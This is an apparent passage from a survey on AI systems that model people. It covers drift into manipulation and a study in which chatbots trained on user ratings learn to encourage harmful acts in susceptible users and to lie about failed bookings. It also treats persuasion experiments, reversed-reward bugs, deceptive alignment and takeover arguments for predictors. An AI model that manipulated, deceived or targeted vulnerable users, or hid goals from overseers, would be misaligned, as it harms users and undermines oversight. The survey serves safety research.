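A model of how messages affect opinion can be used to forecast or to persuade. Let $f(m,u)$ be the predicted effect of message $m$ on the opinion of person $u$. A pollster can use $f$ to forecast how the public will react to an existing leaflet. A system that searches for the message with the largest predicted effect is using $f$ to persuade. Unless the search excludes messages that readers would object to if they understood them, the system will manipulate people whenever $f$ predicts that manipulation works best.

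Drift into manipulation therefore depends on the rest of the system that uses the human model. The system needs a goal or training reward that manipulation would serve. It needs a way to find manipulative actions, either by planning ahead or through training that tries many actions and reinforces the successful ones. It also needs contact with people, so that its outputs can affect them. Taylor's regression has none of these, while a chatbot trained on its users' ratings has all three, even if it never plans more than one reply ahead.

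It also matters whether training rewards a system for changing the thing it predicts. In iterated amplification, developers train a system $X$ to match the answers of a person $H$ who has $X$ to help her, which Garrabrant wrote as

$$X=\text{Amplify}^H(X)$$

The two sides of the equation could agree because $X$ predicts her better, or because $X$ influences her to give more predictable answers. Garrabrant thought that a process searching directly for a solution would have an incentive to manipulate her. But in each round of iterated amplification, training adjusts only the $X$ on the left and treats her answers as fixed, so influencing her brings no reward. He suspected that the incentive might return over many rounds, though perhaps much weaker.

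His fallback position was that even if training never rewards a system for manipulating people, it may reward the system for learning how, because someone who can predict a person in a wide range of situations already knows most of what a manipulator needs. Shah agreed that the skills overlap. This claim is weaker than drift, and it seems correct. It means that a later mistake, such as a badly chosen reward, would do more damage in a system with a good human model than in one without.

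### Whether information about people comes from the task or from oversight

If the knowledge itself is a concern, it matters how a system gets it. Shah thought most of it comes from the task, and pointed to experiments with iterated amplification in which an automatic procedure, instead of a person, broke the problems down. He saw no incentive for the system to manipulate the procedure. If a person gave exactly the same feedback as the procedure, training would produce exactly the same system, so the mere presence of a human supervisor can't create the danger. Garrabrant agreed about those experiments, but thought they were harmless because the tasks were simple and the feedback contained almost no information about how people think.

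Real oversight reveals more about people than feedback on results alone. Feedback on results might show only that a physics system's prediction was wrong by 3%. In process-level feedback, people comment that a step was unclear, that an assumption looked suspicious, or that a different approach would have been more sensible. These comments contain information about the people who make them, because nobody has written down a correct and complete standard for good reasoning that doesn't depend on people.

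This persuaded Shah, who said he had begun the conversation making a stronger claim. He guessed that process-level feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people as it would otherwise have, but a marketing system only about 1% more. He made up the figures, but they could both hold if process-level feedback added the same amount of information about people to any system. If it added 900 units, a physics system that would have had 100 would end up with 1,000, and a marketing system that would have had 90,000 would end up with 90,900.

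Both systems in this example learn the same amount about their overseers, although the 1% figure makes the amount look smaller for marketing. Garrabrant accepted that the total barely changes for a marketing system, but still felt that the feedback brought it somewhat closer to manipulation. He didn't say why, but one possible reason is that process-level feedback teaches the system about the people who are supposed to stop it, rather than about customers.

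Developers could judge only a system's results and give no process-level feedback. Garrabrant and Shah both disliked this, because amplification and debate would lose much of their purpose and the uncorrected system might reach its results by very strange reasoning. They saw a trade-off between two risks that are hard to compare. Supervising a system's reasoning teaches it about people, but without that supervision people know less about how it reasons. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both risks. Shah became slightly more interested in avoiding human models but still wouldn't have put resources into it. He did favour steering AI towards work like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which developers can do without settling the argument about oversight.

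### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

The most direct experimental evidence on drift comes from a system with a reward, a training process that reinforces whatever works, and contact with users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positively or negatively. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process.

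They set up four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

- Users in a therapy-like chat said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed, and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
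- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their own opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

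Real users of a therapy chatbot wouldn't all reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran that setting with a mixture of users. A few users, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest, whose descriptions suggested they made their own decisions, didn't. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. This didn't require the descriptions to call anyone gullible.

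A made-up example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 5% of the time, while susceptible users approve of honest advice 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval when 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 6.7% |
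| Encourages only susceptible users | 80.2% |

A chatbot that couldn't tell its users apart would do best by being honest with all of them. Only a chatbot that can recognise the susceptible users can gain the extra 1.4 points, so in this example the harm depends on a model of the individual user.

Targeting also makes the harm harder to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. At that rate, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on published benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, which don't reproduce the cues it learned to respond to. Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about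 the booking, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead.

They then had a chatbot from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. Quite often the reasoning also showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit, which an attentive overseer could have caught. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so an overseer couldn't take either the concern for users' well-being or the plan to deceive them at face value. This supports Garrabrant's view that overseers will struggle to tell helpful reasoning about people from harmful reasoning.

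The study shows that a safety-trained chatbot can become manipulative when training rewards manipulation. It doesn't show that predicting people leads to manipulation without such a reward. The researchers simulated the users and designed the users' ratings to be exploitable. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They say a small minority of users rewarding a chatbot in these ways would be enough to make it manipulative, but they don't claim to know how many real users would do so.

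The study also distinguishes users from the paid annotators who rate answers in ordinary RLHF. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals things about herself in the conversation she then rates, so the chatbot could learn to tailor its tricks to her.

### Persuading people without a profile of them

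Systems can also become very persuasive without detailed knowledge of the person they are talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent models from several companies with people who had strong reasons to try hard. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

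| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The table's row for coached debaters gives the AI's lead within their own study, so it adds up to a slightly different total.

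The AI systems seem to have won mainly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and at their speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

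This suggests that the models relied on a general skill, because their advantage came from saying more. If it had come from a deeper understanding of each person, some of it might have remained when the models had to write less. The test isn't conclusive, since shorter messages also leave less room to use such an understanding, and a model can learn quite a lot about someone from what she writes in 14 minutes.

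The researchers found the same advantage when they measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. They also couldn't detect an effect on a new decision about donating. An AI system that talks to someone every day might have a more lasting influence, but nobody tested that here.

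Persuasion isn't always manipulation. Someone who changes her mind after hearing accurate and relevant facts probably wouldn't object if she learned how it happened. But participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which makes it hard for the person being persuaded to detect manipulation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

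### What knowing the individual adds

To find the effect of modelling a particular person, researchers have to compare a system that has information about her with one that doesn't. Using $f(m,u)$ again for the effect of message $m$ on person $u$, the most that tailoring can add is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_m f(m,u)\big]-\max_m \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(m,u)\big]$$

The first term is the average effect if everyone gets the message that works best on them, and the second is the average effect of the best single message. Suppose the city has equal numbers of drivers and train passengers. A leaflet about journey times moves passengers by 12 points and drivers by 4, and a leaflet about traffic moves passengers by 6 and drivers by 8. The journey-time leaflet is the best single one, with an average effect of 8 points. Giving each group the leaflet that works best on it raises the average to 10, so tailoring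 adds 2 points. If the journey-time leaflet worked best on everyone, tailoring would add nothing, however accurately the system modelled its readers.

Experiments with real people have given different impressions of how large this gain is. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant they were debating, such as age, gender and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without them, there was no reliable difference between GPT-4 and human opponents.

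*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a much larger study with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect. Extra training for persuasion increased that effect by up to 51%, and the choice of prompt by up to 27%. Because of its size, this study is the better guide to political persuasion in a single conversation. In both studies, though, the models had far less information about people than an assistant that has kept notes on someone for a year.

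Stored information about users seems to affect sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test how models behave when they have some history with a user. A stored profile of the user was associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a reported 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was synthetic and not about the user at all, so part of the increase may not come from modelling the user. Models also mirrored a user's point of view more, but only when they could accurately infer her views from the conversations, as we would expect if mirroring depended on a model of the individual.

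Thirty-eight people is a small sample, and agreeing too readily is very different from targeting vulnerable users. But both involve knowing something about the user. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot had to recognise a susceptible user before it could treat her differently. A profile kept between conversations would make this easier. So far, the evidence suggests that knowing the individual matters more for finding the few people who will reward a harmful answer than for changing political opinions, where making more claims seems to work on nearly everyone.

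### The same ability in honest communication

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what other people believe, want and feel, and people need it for ordinary conversation. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) illustrates this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning. When someone says "It's cold in here" to get her listener to close a window, she also intends him to recognise that intention. To communicate in this sense, she has to consider what he will think she intends. Deceiving him also requires thinking about his beliefs, because she has to intend him to believe something false.

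Street describes how this ability could help users of language models. A system that can tell how much a user already understands can leave out what she knows and explain the rest at the right level. It could also describe its own actions in enough detail for her to check them, but not so much that she gets lost. This would help oversight, because an overseer can't correct a system whose explanations she can't follow.

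Street also describes how the same adjustments can go wrong. Researchers have found that language models give less accurate answers to people who seem less able to judge those answers. A system that predicts how its answers will make someone feel may also choose an answer that pleases her now over one that serves her longer-term goals. Street's example is a voter who wants the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases.

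It is less certain how much of this ability current systems have. Ward reports that language models sometimes do better than people on standard tests, such as recognising that a character in a story has a false belief, but that their results can vary greatly with the wording of the prompt. A system that is unreliable at such tasks could misjudge what someone knows even when it is trying to help.

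Noticing that someone is being misled takes the same skill as misleading her. Suppose many residents wrongly believe that the new transit line will stop at the hospital. A planner that knows about the mistake could correct it in the first sentence of the leaflet, or avoid the subject until after the vote. Both would require the same model of the residents' beliefs. Garrabrant's restriction on all reasoning about people would prevent the planner from exploiting the mistake, but also from noticing it.

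## Reversed goals, threats, simulated minds and inner agents

A planner that lets residents keep believing in a hospital stop does a familiar kind of harm. *Thoughts on Human Models* also considers rarer and much worse outcomes. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that, whatever the chance that bugs in an advanced AI system lead to catastrophe, the very worst catastrophes seem more likely if the system has human models, because those catastrophes depend on information about people.

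The worst outcomes are worse than extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for outcomes that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A system with no interest in people might kill them all because they were in its way, but it would have little reason to keep them alive in misery, which would take extra effort and some knowledge of what hurts them.

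Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a bug could reverse a system's goals, and that outsiders could threaten whatever the system valued. They also worried that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict people might develop parts with goals of their own.

### Getting the sign wrong

Developers who want a system to do one limited task might make such a bad mistake that it pursues some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective were abstract, such as solving puzzles, than closely connected to human preferences. Their toy example of such a mistake is a plus sign where there should be a minus.

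Let $V$ be an objective that ranks outcomes exactly as people would on reflection. A system that maximises $V$ and one that maximises $-V$ could differ by a single character of code. To write $V$, developers must describe what makes a life go badly, and a system that maximises $-V$ would pursue what they described.

| Objective | What the system aims for | What it aims for with the sign reversed |
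|---|---|---|
| Human values | People's lives go as well as possible | People's lives go as badly as possible |
| Solved puzzles | As much puzzle-solving machinery as possible | No solved puzzles anywhere |

A system with the puzzle objective might take apart everything people need to live. If the objective's sign were reversed, the system might kill people to stop them from solving puzzles. But it would have no reason to make anyone suffer in either case.

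Every goal has an opposite, but engineers don't usually worry about this. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, from Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other subjects, gives the example of a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34. A very similar machine would get −34, and the calculator's makers just try to prevent that error. The article accepts this approach for extinction, because any system powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from one that would destroy it. It treats fates worse than death differently, because they are bad enough that even tiny probabilities matter, and because so few objectives lead to them that designers can stay well away from those that do.

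Developers could try to do this by adding a decoy. They give the system the objective $V+W$, where $W$ ranks a harmless event as the worst possible one, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a certain code on it. If the sign flips, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than any other pointless project. Arbital explains that this wouldn't work because the system could realise that nobody would ever make such a paper if its objective didn't mention it, so it would leave $W$ out of any successor it built. A decoy event that sometimes happens anyway might avoid this problem, as long as the penalty was too small to distract the system from everything else.

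The preferred approach on the Arbital page is not to describe fates worse than death to an early system at all. The people who label examples for it could mark both death and anything worse as "bad". Readers of the page objected that such a system would be indifferent between extinction and something worse, and that it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. It is also hard to see how a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because to find out whether someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain.

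This second difficulty is serious for a system that learns human values in general. But a system can model suffering in detail without having an objective that refers to it. A language model is trained on many descriptions of pain. Even so, if its objective were to solve puzzles and the sign were reversed, it would have no reason to cause pain. The argument from reversed goals is therefore a much stronger reason to keep detailed human values out of the objective than to keep knowledge of people out of the system.

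### A training run with the wrong sign

Developers have made this mistake at least once. Ziegler and colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were using RLHF to train a model to continue text in a positive tone when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for differing from the original model. The researchers report that the resulting model learned to write negative text that was still natural language.

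The researchers had told their raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

This result depended on information about people. The reward came from human ratings, so the bug produced the kind of text that raters had been told to rate lowest. If the reward had counted rhymes, the same bug would have produced fluent text that didn't rhyme.

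The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A commenter in the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* replied that the output was nowhere near maximally bad, and that reversing the reward of an AI programmer would just make it write useless code. The commenter is right that obscene text is far from the worst thing imaginable, but the case shows that a reversed reward can produce fluent output aimed at what people dislike, which might have seemed the least plausible step in the argument.

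It also shows how people can catch the error. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing an idea from Toyota, whose factory workers can pull a cord to stop production. If any rater could have stopped the training, one of them might have done so while the researchers were asleep.

Rohin Shah objected that the argument relies on an unrealistic picture of AI development, in which developers build a general-purpose optimiser, insert a mathematical description of its goal, and can never correct it afterwards. He said that nobody had described another way this sort of mistake would be very bad. The 2019 bug fits his view. Training changes a network gradually, and people can check its output along the way and rerun the training with the right sign. A trained network probably contains no single number that would reverse all its goals if its sign were flipped.

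But correction works only if the system allows it. In Carey's shutdown example, a programmer's sign error also removed the system's reason to obey the person trying to switch it off. The argument from reversed goals still applies to a system that has an explicit objective and can resist correction. It is much weaker for systems trained with current methods, as long as someone checks the output.

### Almost the right values

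An objective can also favor the worst outcome without a sign error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose values have passed a test of how closely they match people's. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn.

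| Trains that turn | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but it values the crash most. How much this matters depends on how hard the agent optimises. One rule in the paper multiplies each outcome's starting probability by $e^{kg}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $g$ is the outcome's value to the agent and $k$ is the agent's optimising power. If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the crash has a 25% chance at $k=0$, about 70% at $k=10$ and over 99% at $k=50$. The average value to people falls from 0.50 to 0.26 and then to 0.01.

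With 20 switches there would be more than a million combinations, and an agent could value all but one of them correctly and still prefer the worst. Cross and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the test allows even one wrong value and people consider no outcome perfect. They also prove that in a continuous world, where outcomes vary smoothly, for any test that allows some error, however strict, there is an agent that passes it and whose favourite outcome is people's worst.

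An agent that cares about all the same things as people can still be unsafe, because it may weigh them differently. In another of the paper's examples, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it can still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

These proofs show that such agents exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they don't show how often training would produce one. The proof for continuous worlds takes people's real values and adds a thin spike where those values are lowest. The researchers admit that this shape isn't natural, and they expect the most natural agents that pass a strict test to be well aligned. There is no reason for an ordinary mistake to put the spike there, whereas a sign error automatically puts the peak at the worst outcome. The result is better evidence for limiting how hard a system optimises,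 which the researchers recommend, than for leaving human values out of the system.

Reducing Suffering, the website of the researcher Brian Tomasik, uses the term "near miss" for alignment that is almost right, and warns that some near misses could cause astronomical suffering. One commenter on the 2019 essay argued that a system maximising paperclips would probably just get rid of people, whereas one maximising something like happiness would be trying to change something about human brains, so its failures could look like torture.

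Another commenter doubted that near misses are worse on average. A nearly aligned system might still have enough compassion to avoid causing suffering, while a paperclip-maximizing system would have no compassion to stop it from threatening people with suffering. Researchers can't settle this because nobody knows which mistakes are likely.

### Threatening what a system values

Suppose a system controls something valuable, such as a city's budget, and cares about the people who live there. Somebody who wants the money could threaten to hurt them unless the system hands it over. If the system believes that the threat has probability $q$ of being real and that carrying it out would do damage $d$, a simple calculation favours giving in when the price $c$ is low enough:

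$$c<q\,d$$

A blackmailer can ask for more when $d$ is larger, so the most effective threat is the outcome the system considers worst. If the system has human values, that is also the worst outcome for people. Arbital warns that a system vulnerable to blackmail would make such outcomes more likely, because it gives others a reason to prepare them. A system that cared only about puzzles would give in to threats against its puzzles, but carrying out those threats wouldn't hurt anyone.

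The calculation leaves out why the blackmailer made the threat. If he knew the system would never give in, he would have nothing to gain by making it. The danger is therefore greatest for a system that has the right values but a bad policy for dealing with threats.

Shah thought this argument conflicted with the aim of alignment. Either a system shares your values and others can use them against it, he argued, or it doesn't share them and threats against it don't hurt you. He would choose alignment. A second commenter, who had worked on this problem, pointed out that any person or system with goals faces it, so it isn't really a risk from bugs. He suggested that extra "surrogate" goals, which would attract threats as Arbital's decoy does, might solve part of the problem.

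Someone replied to Shah that a system could share people's values and still respond badly to threats because of a mistake, and that designers should try to keep such a mistake from becoming a disaster. Shah expected a neural network to handle threats through messy reasoning, as people do, rather than through a separate component that developers could get right or wrong. He also thought that people want an AI system to be cautious about huge decisions in unfamiliar situations, so a system that surrendered everything to a blackmailer without asking anyone would already have failed to do what they wanted.

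Shah's argument is stronger. Making the system indifferent to people would remove one target for blackmail, but a blackmailer could still threaten the system's owners directly, and the owners would have a system that didn't care what happened to them. The remaining concern is that systems that control a lot could make large concessions on their own. Requiring human approval for such concessions would address much of this concern and let the system keep its human model.

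### Simulated people who might matter

Some computations might produce beings that can feel pleasure and pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant argued that mind crime is more likely if a system models people, because people matter morally and a model of them might share whatever properties make them matter.

People disagree about which properties those are. One commenter on the essay quoted the legal scholar Gary Francione, who holds that only sentience counts and that being clever has no bearing on whether others may use you in an experiment. On this view, a crude model that felt pain would matter morally, even though a model that copied everything a person says but felt nothing would not. Other people might also count having preferences and acting on them, which a model could perhaps do without feeling anything.

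Most of the human models that developers use today seem unlikely to count as simulated minds based on what they represent. A reward model turns text into a score, and a forecast of passenger numbers represents passengers only as a total. The concern grows as a model reproduces more of a particular person's mental processes.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a company run by asking a system to predict an interview with a successful executive, such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that somebody was using his answers to run a company, and conclude that he was in a simulation. Their concern is that he might then stop behaving like the real Gates. A simulation that can work out its own situation reproduces far more of a person than a score does, but that doesn't show that the simulated Gates would feel anything, since a system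 can write "I think I am being simulated" because that is the most likely next sentence.

Scale is another reason for concern. Suppose the transit planner tested 10,000 designs by simulating a million passengers for a day on each, which makes 10 billion simulated days. Even if there were only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the simulated passengers could feel anything, the expected total would be a million days of experienced commuting, much of it on very bad networks. A planner that only counted passengers, without simulating their minds, would avoid this risk.

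Shah replied that mind crime is worth worrying about if alignment will probably fail, but that if alignment succeeds, people would presumably stop the harm fairly quickly. He was relying on the total view in ethics, in which the value of the future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. A few bad years change that sum very little if a very long and good future follows.

His reply assumes that people would find out. Many people could be running harmful simulations without knowing it, and they would need either a good theory of which computations feel things or a system that alerted them. The reply is also less reassuring to someone who thinks that later happiness can't make up for cruelty to a particular individual. Nobody has an agreed test for whether a computation can suffer, so the argument is hard to confirm or dismiss. It supports using the least detailed model that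 a task needs, which is a much weaker demand than using none.

### Goal-directed parts inside a predictor

People pursue goals, so predicting their behavior involves working out how they would pursue those goals. To predict a good chess player's moves, for example, a system has to find good moves. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that the search for a way to predict goal-directed reasoners can come to include candidates that are themselves goal-directed reasoners. Training might select one of these because it predicts well, and its goal might not be the one the developers intended.

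They thought human modelling made this slightly more likely. Shah agreed that the effect would be small, but didn't accept that a system that predicts human preferences is always at greater risk. A system that designs transistors may also need to plan, and could acquire a goal-directed part without modelling anyone.

Predicting people may also be safer than most alternatives. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so the claim that it would cause extinction needs a careful argument.

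Cohen and Hutter examine six such arguments. Half of them involve a part of the system that takes over.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction can require decisions about what to think about. The part of the system that makes those decisions has accuracy as its goal, and it might seize control of the world to get more resources for predicting. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. It may know a lot about the Earth, but the simplest account of its own actions says that they have no effect there, and nothing in its past contradicts that account.
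- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to imitate human planning must contain the ability to plan, which it could use for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan is only an output. Suppose the system works out how somebody would get computers manufactured by sending emails. The result is a list of emails, and the calculation doesn't send them.
- A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, described deceptive alignment. Applied to imitation, the idea is that a part with its own goal imitates people during training so that training won't change it, and pursues its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part has little reason to believe in a world that continues after the current calculation. They add that while training lasts, its only useful job is to approve the output of whatever does the imitating. A rock could do that job, so training would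 tend to replace the part with something simpler.

The other arguments suggest that the system would imitate the wrong thing.

- David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so a system might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success. A system clever enough to take over would be able to tell the two apart.
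- Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and that they will slip in well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same explanation without the beings is simpler, and that a predictor would prefer it.
- Gwern Branwen wrote a story in 2022 in which a system comes to see its own past actions as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues it. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would describe a takeover without containing a plan that works.

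The reply about emails is convincing for a system that only outputs predictions, but it is weaker if developers connect the output to an email account. The reply to deceptive alignment is less certain. Cohen and Hutter say their point about the rock is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built. They also acknowledge that some of the people they answer offered their ideas only as possibilities.

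Their conclusion covers little beyond imitation. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They consider those agents dangerous and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. Today's chatbots fall between the two, since developers first train them to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the further training on user feedback taught a chatbot to target susceptible users. So even if the case for imitation is right about the prediction stage, it doesn't carry over to a finished chatbot.

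### Predicting an AI instead of a person

Hubinger and colleagues agree with part of this. They think that a system trained only to predict is the easiest kind to keep free of hidden goals, because prediction is a simple objective. Their main concern is whom it predicts, since AI systems write some of the internet text that language models learn from. When they had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, the article ended with a statement that an AI had written it. This is weak evidence, because developers had trained that model further after the prediction stage, which may have made it more likely to mention AI. When Hubinger and colleagues instead asked for the author at the start of the article, the model named someone called Sophia.

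The danger is greatest when users ask for something better than people usually produce. Hubinger and colleagues compare records of exceptionally strong chess games from 1990 and 2022. The players in 1990 were most likely two brilliant people, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers. Similarly, if researchers ask a predictor to continue a document that contains a complete solution to AI alignment, its output depends on whether a person or an AI is more likely to have written that document.

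Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% probability to a hostile superintelligent AI already existing, and a 100% probability to such an AI producing the document to mislead its readers. If people had a 50% chance of writing the document without that AI, Bayes' rule gives only about a 2% probability that the AI wrote it. If people had a 0.1% chance, that probability rises to about 91%, and the predictor will most likely output its prediction of what a hostile AI would write.

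A predictor could produce something dangerous by writing what a hostile superintelligence would write, even if it has never seen one and isn't one itself. A human researcher who tried to do the same could too, and nobody should trust her advice while she was doing it. Cohen and Hutter could answer Branwen's story by pointing to the limits of its human author, but that answer doesn't work here because the predictor is no longer trying to imitate a human author.

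Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep the system predicting people. Researchers could describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories. That lowers the chance that somebody builds a hostile AI later, but not the 1% chance that one already exists and has faked the evidence. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data. They would have to catch all of it, because if any remained, the system would be very unlikely to learn never to predict AI-written text. Even then, a hostile AI might persuade people to write what it wanted. Splitting a hard problem into many modest requests would make each answer more plausible as human work. But if each request has an independent 1% chance of getting a hostile AI's answer, researchers should expect about one such answer per hundred requests.

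The last option they discuss is to ask only for things that people could plausibly have produced, which limits how useful the system can be. The concern about inner agents was that modelling people could make a system more dangerous, but here the system needs a good model of people and has to keep using it, because a request is safer when a human author remains the most likely explanation for the answer.

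## Keeping a human model but restricting its use

Several designs let a system keep its knowledge of people but change what training rewards it for doing with that knowledge. For example, developers can't easily make an AI transit planner forget that residents wrongly expect a stop at the hospital, but they may be able to keep it from gaining anything by exploiting the mistake. Garrabrant, by contrast, wanted to stop systems from reasoning about people at all, because he doubted that overseers could tell harmless reasoning about people from manipulation.

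Suppose the planner earns reward both for a network that runs well and for residents' support. It can then raise its reward by designing a better network or by writing a leaflet that changes residents' opinions. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whichever yields more reward, and a good model of the residents makes it easier to change their opinions.

### Taking opinion out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving effects that pass through people's opinions out of the system's calculation. They call something like opinion "delicate" because it is hard to say what value it should have, and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Few people would want to write a reward function that specifies the right political beliefs, for example. The proposal relies on a result about causal diagrams. A system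 can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

Let $a$ be the planner's action and $Z_a$ the opinion that results from it. Ordinary training maximises $U(a, Z_a)$. A path-specific objective replaces the resulting opinion with the one that some default action $\bar a$ would have produced, such as publishing no leaflet:

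$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

In this made-up example, residents' support would be 4 without a leaflet.

| Proposal | Network quality | Support | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good network, plain leaflet | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Worse network, misleading leaflet | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

The ordinary planner chooses the misleading leaflet, and the path-specific planner chooses the good network. The path-specific planner can still use all its information about where residents travel. But it isn't rewarded for correcting their mistake about the hospital, because a correction also works by changing their opinion.

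Farquhar and his co-authors tested the idea on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The path-specific agent values the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it sees no value in that path and takes the long one. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path. A planner built this way wouldn't try to mislead residents, but it might well take advantage of a mistake they had already made.

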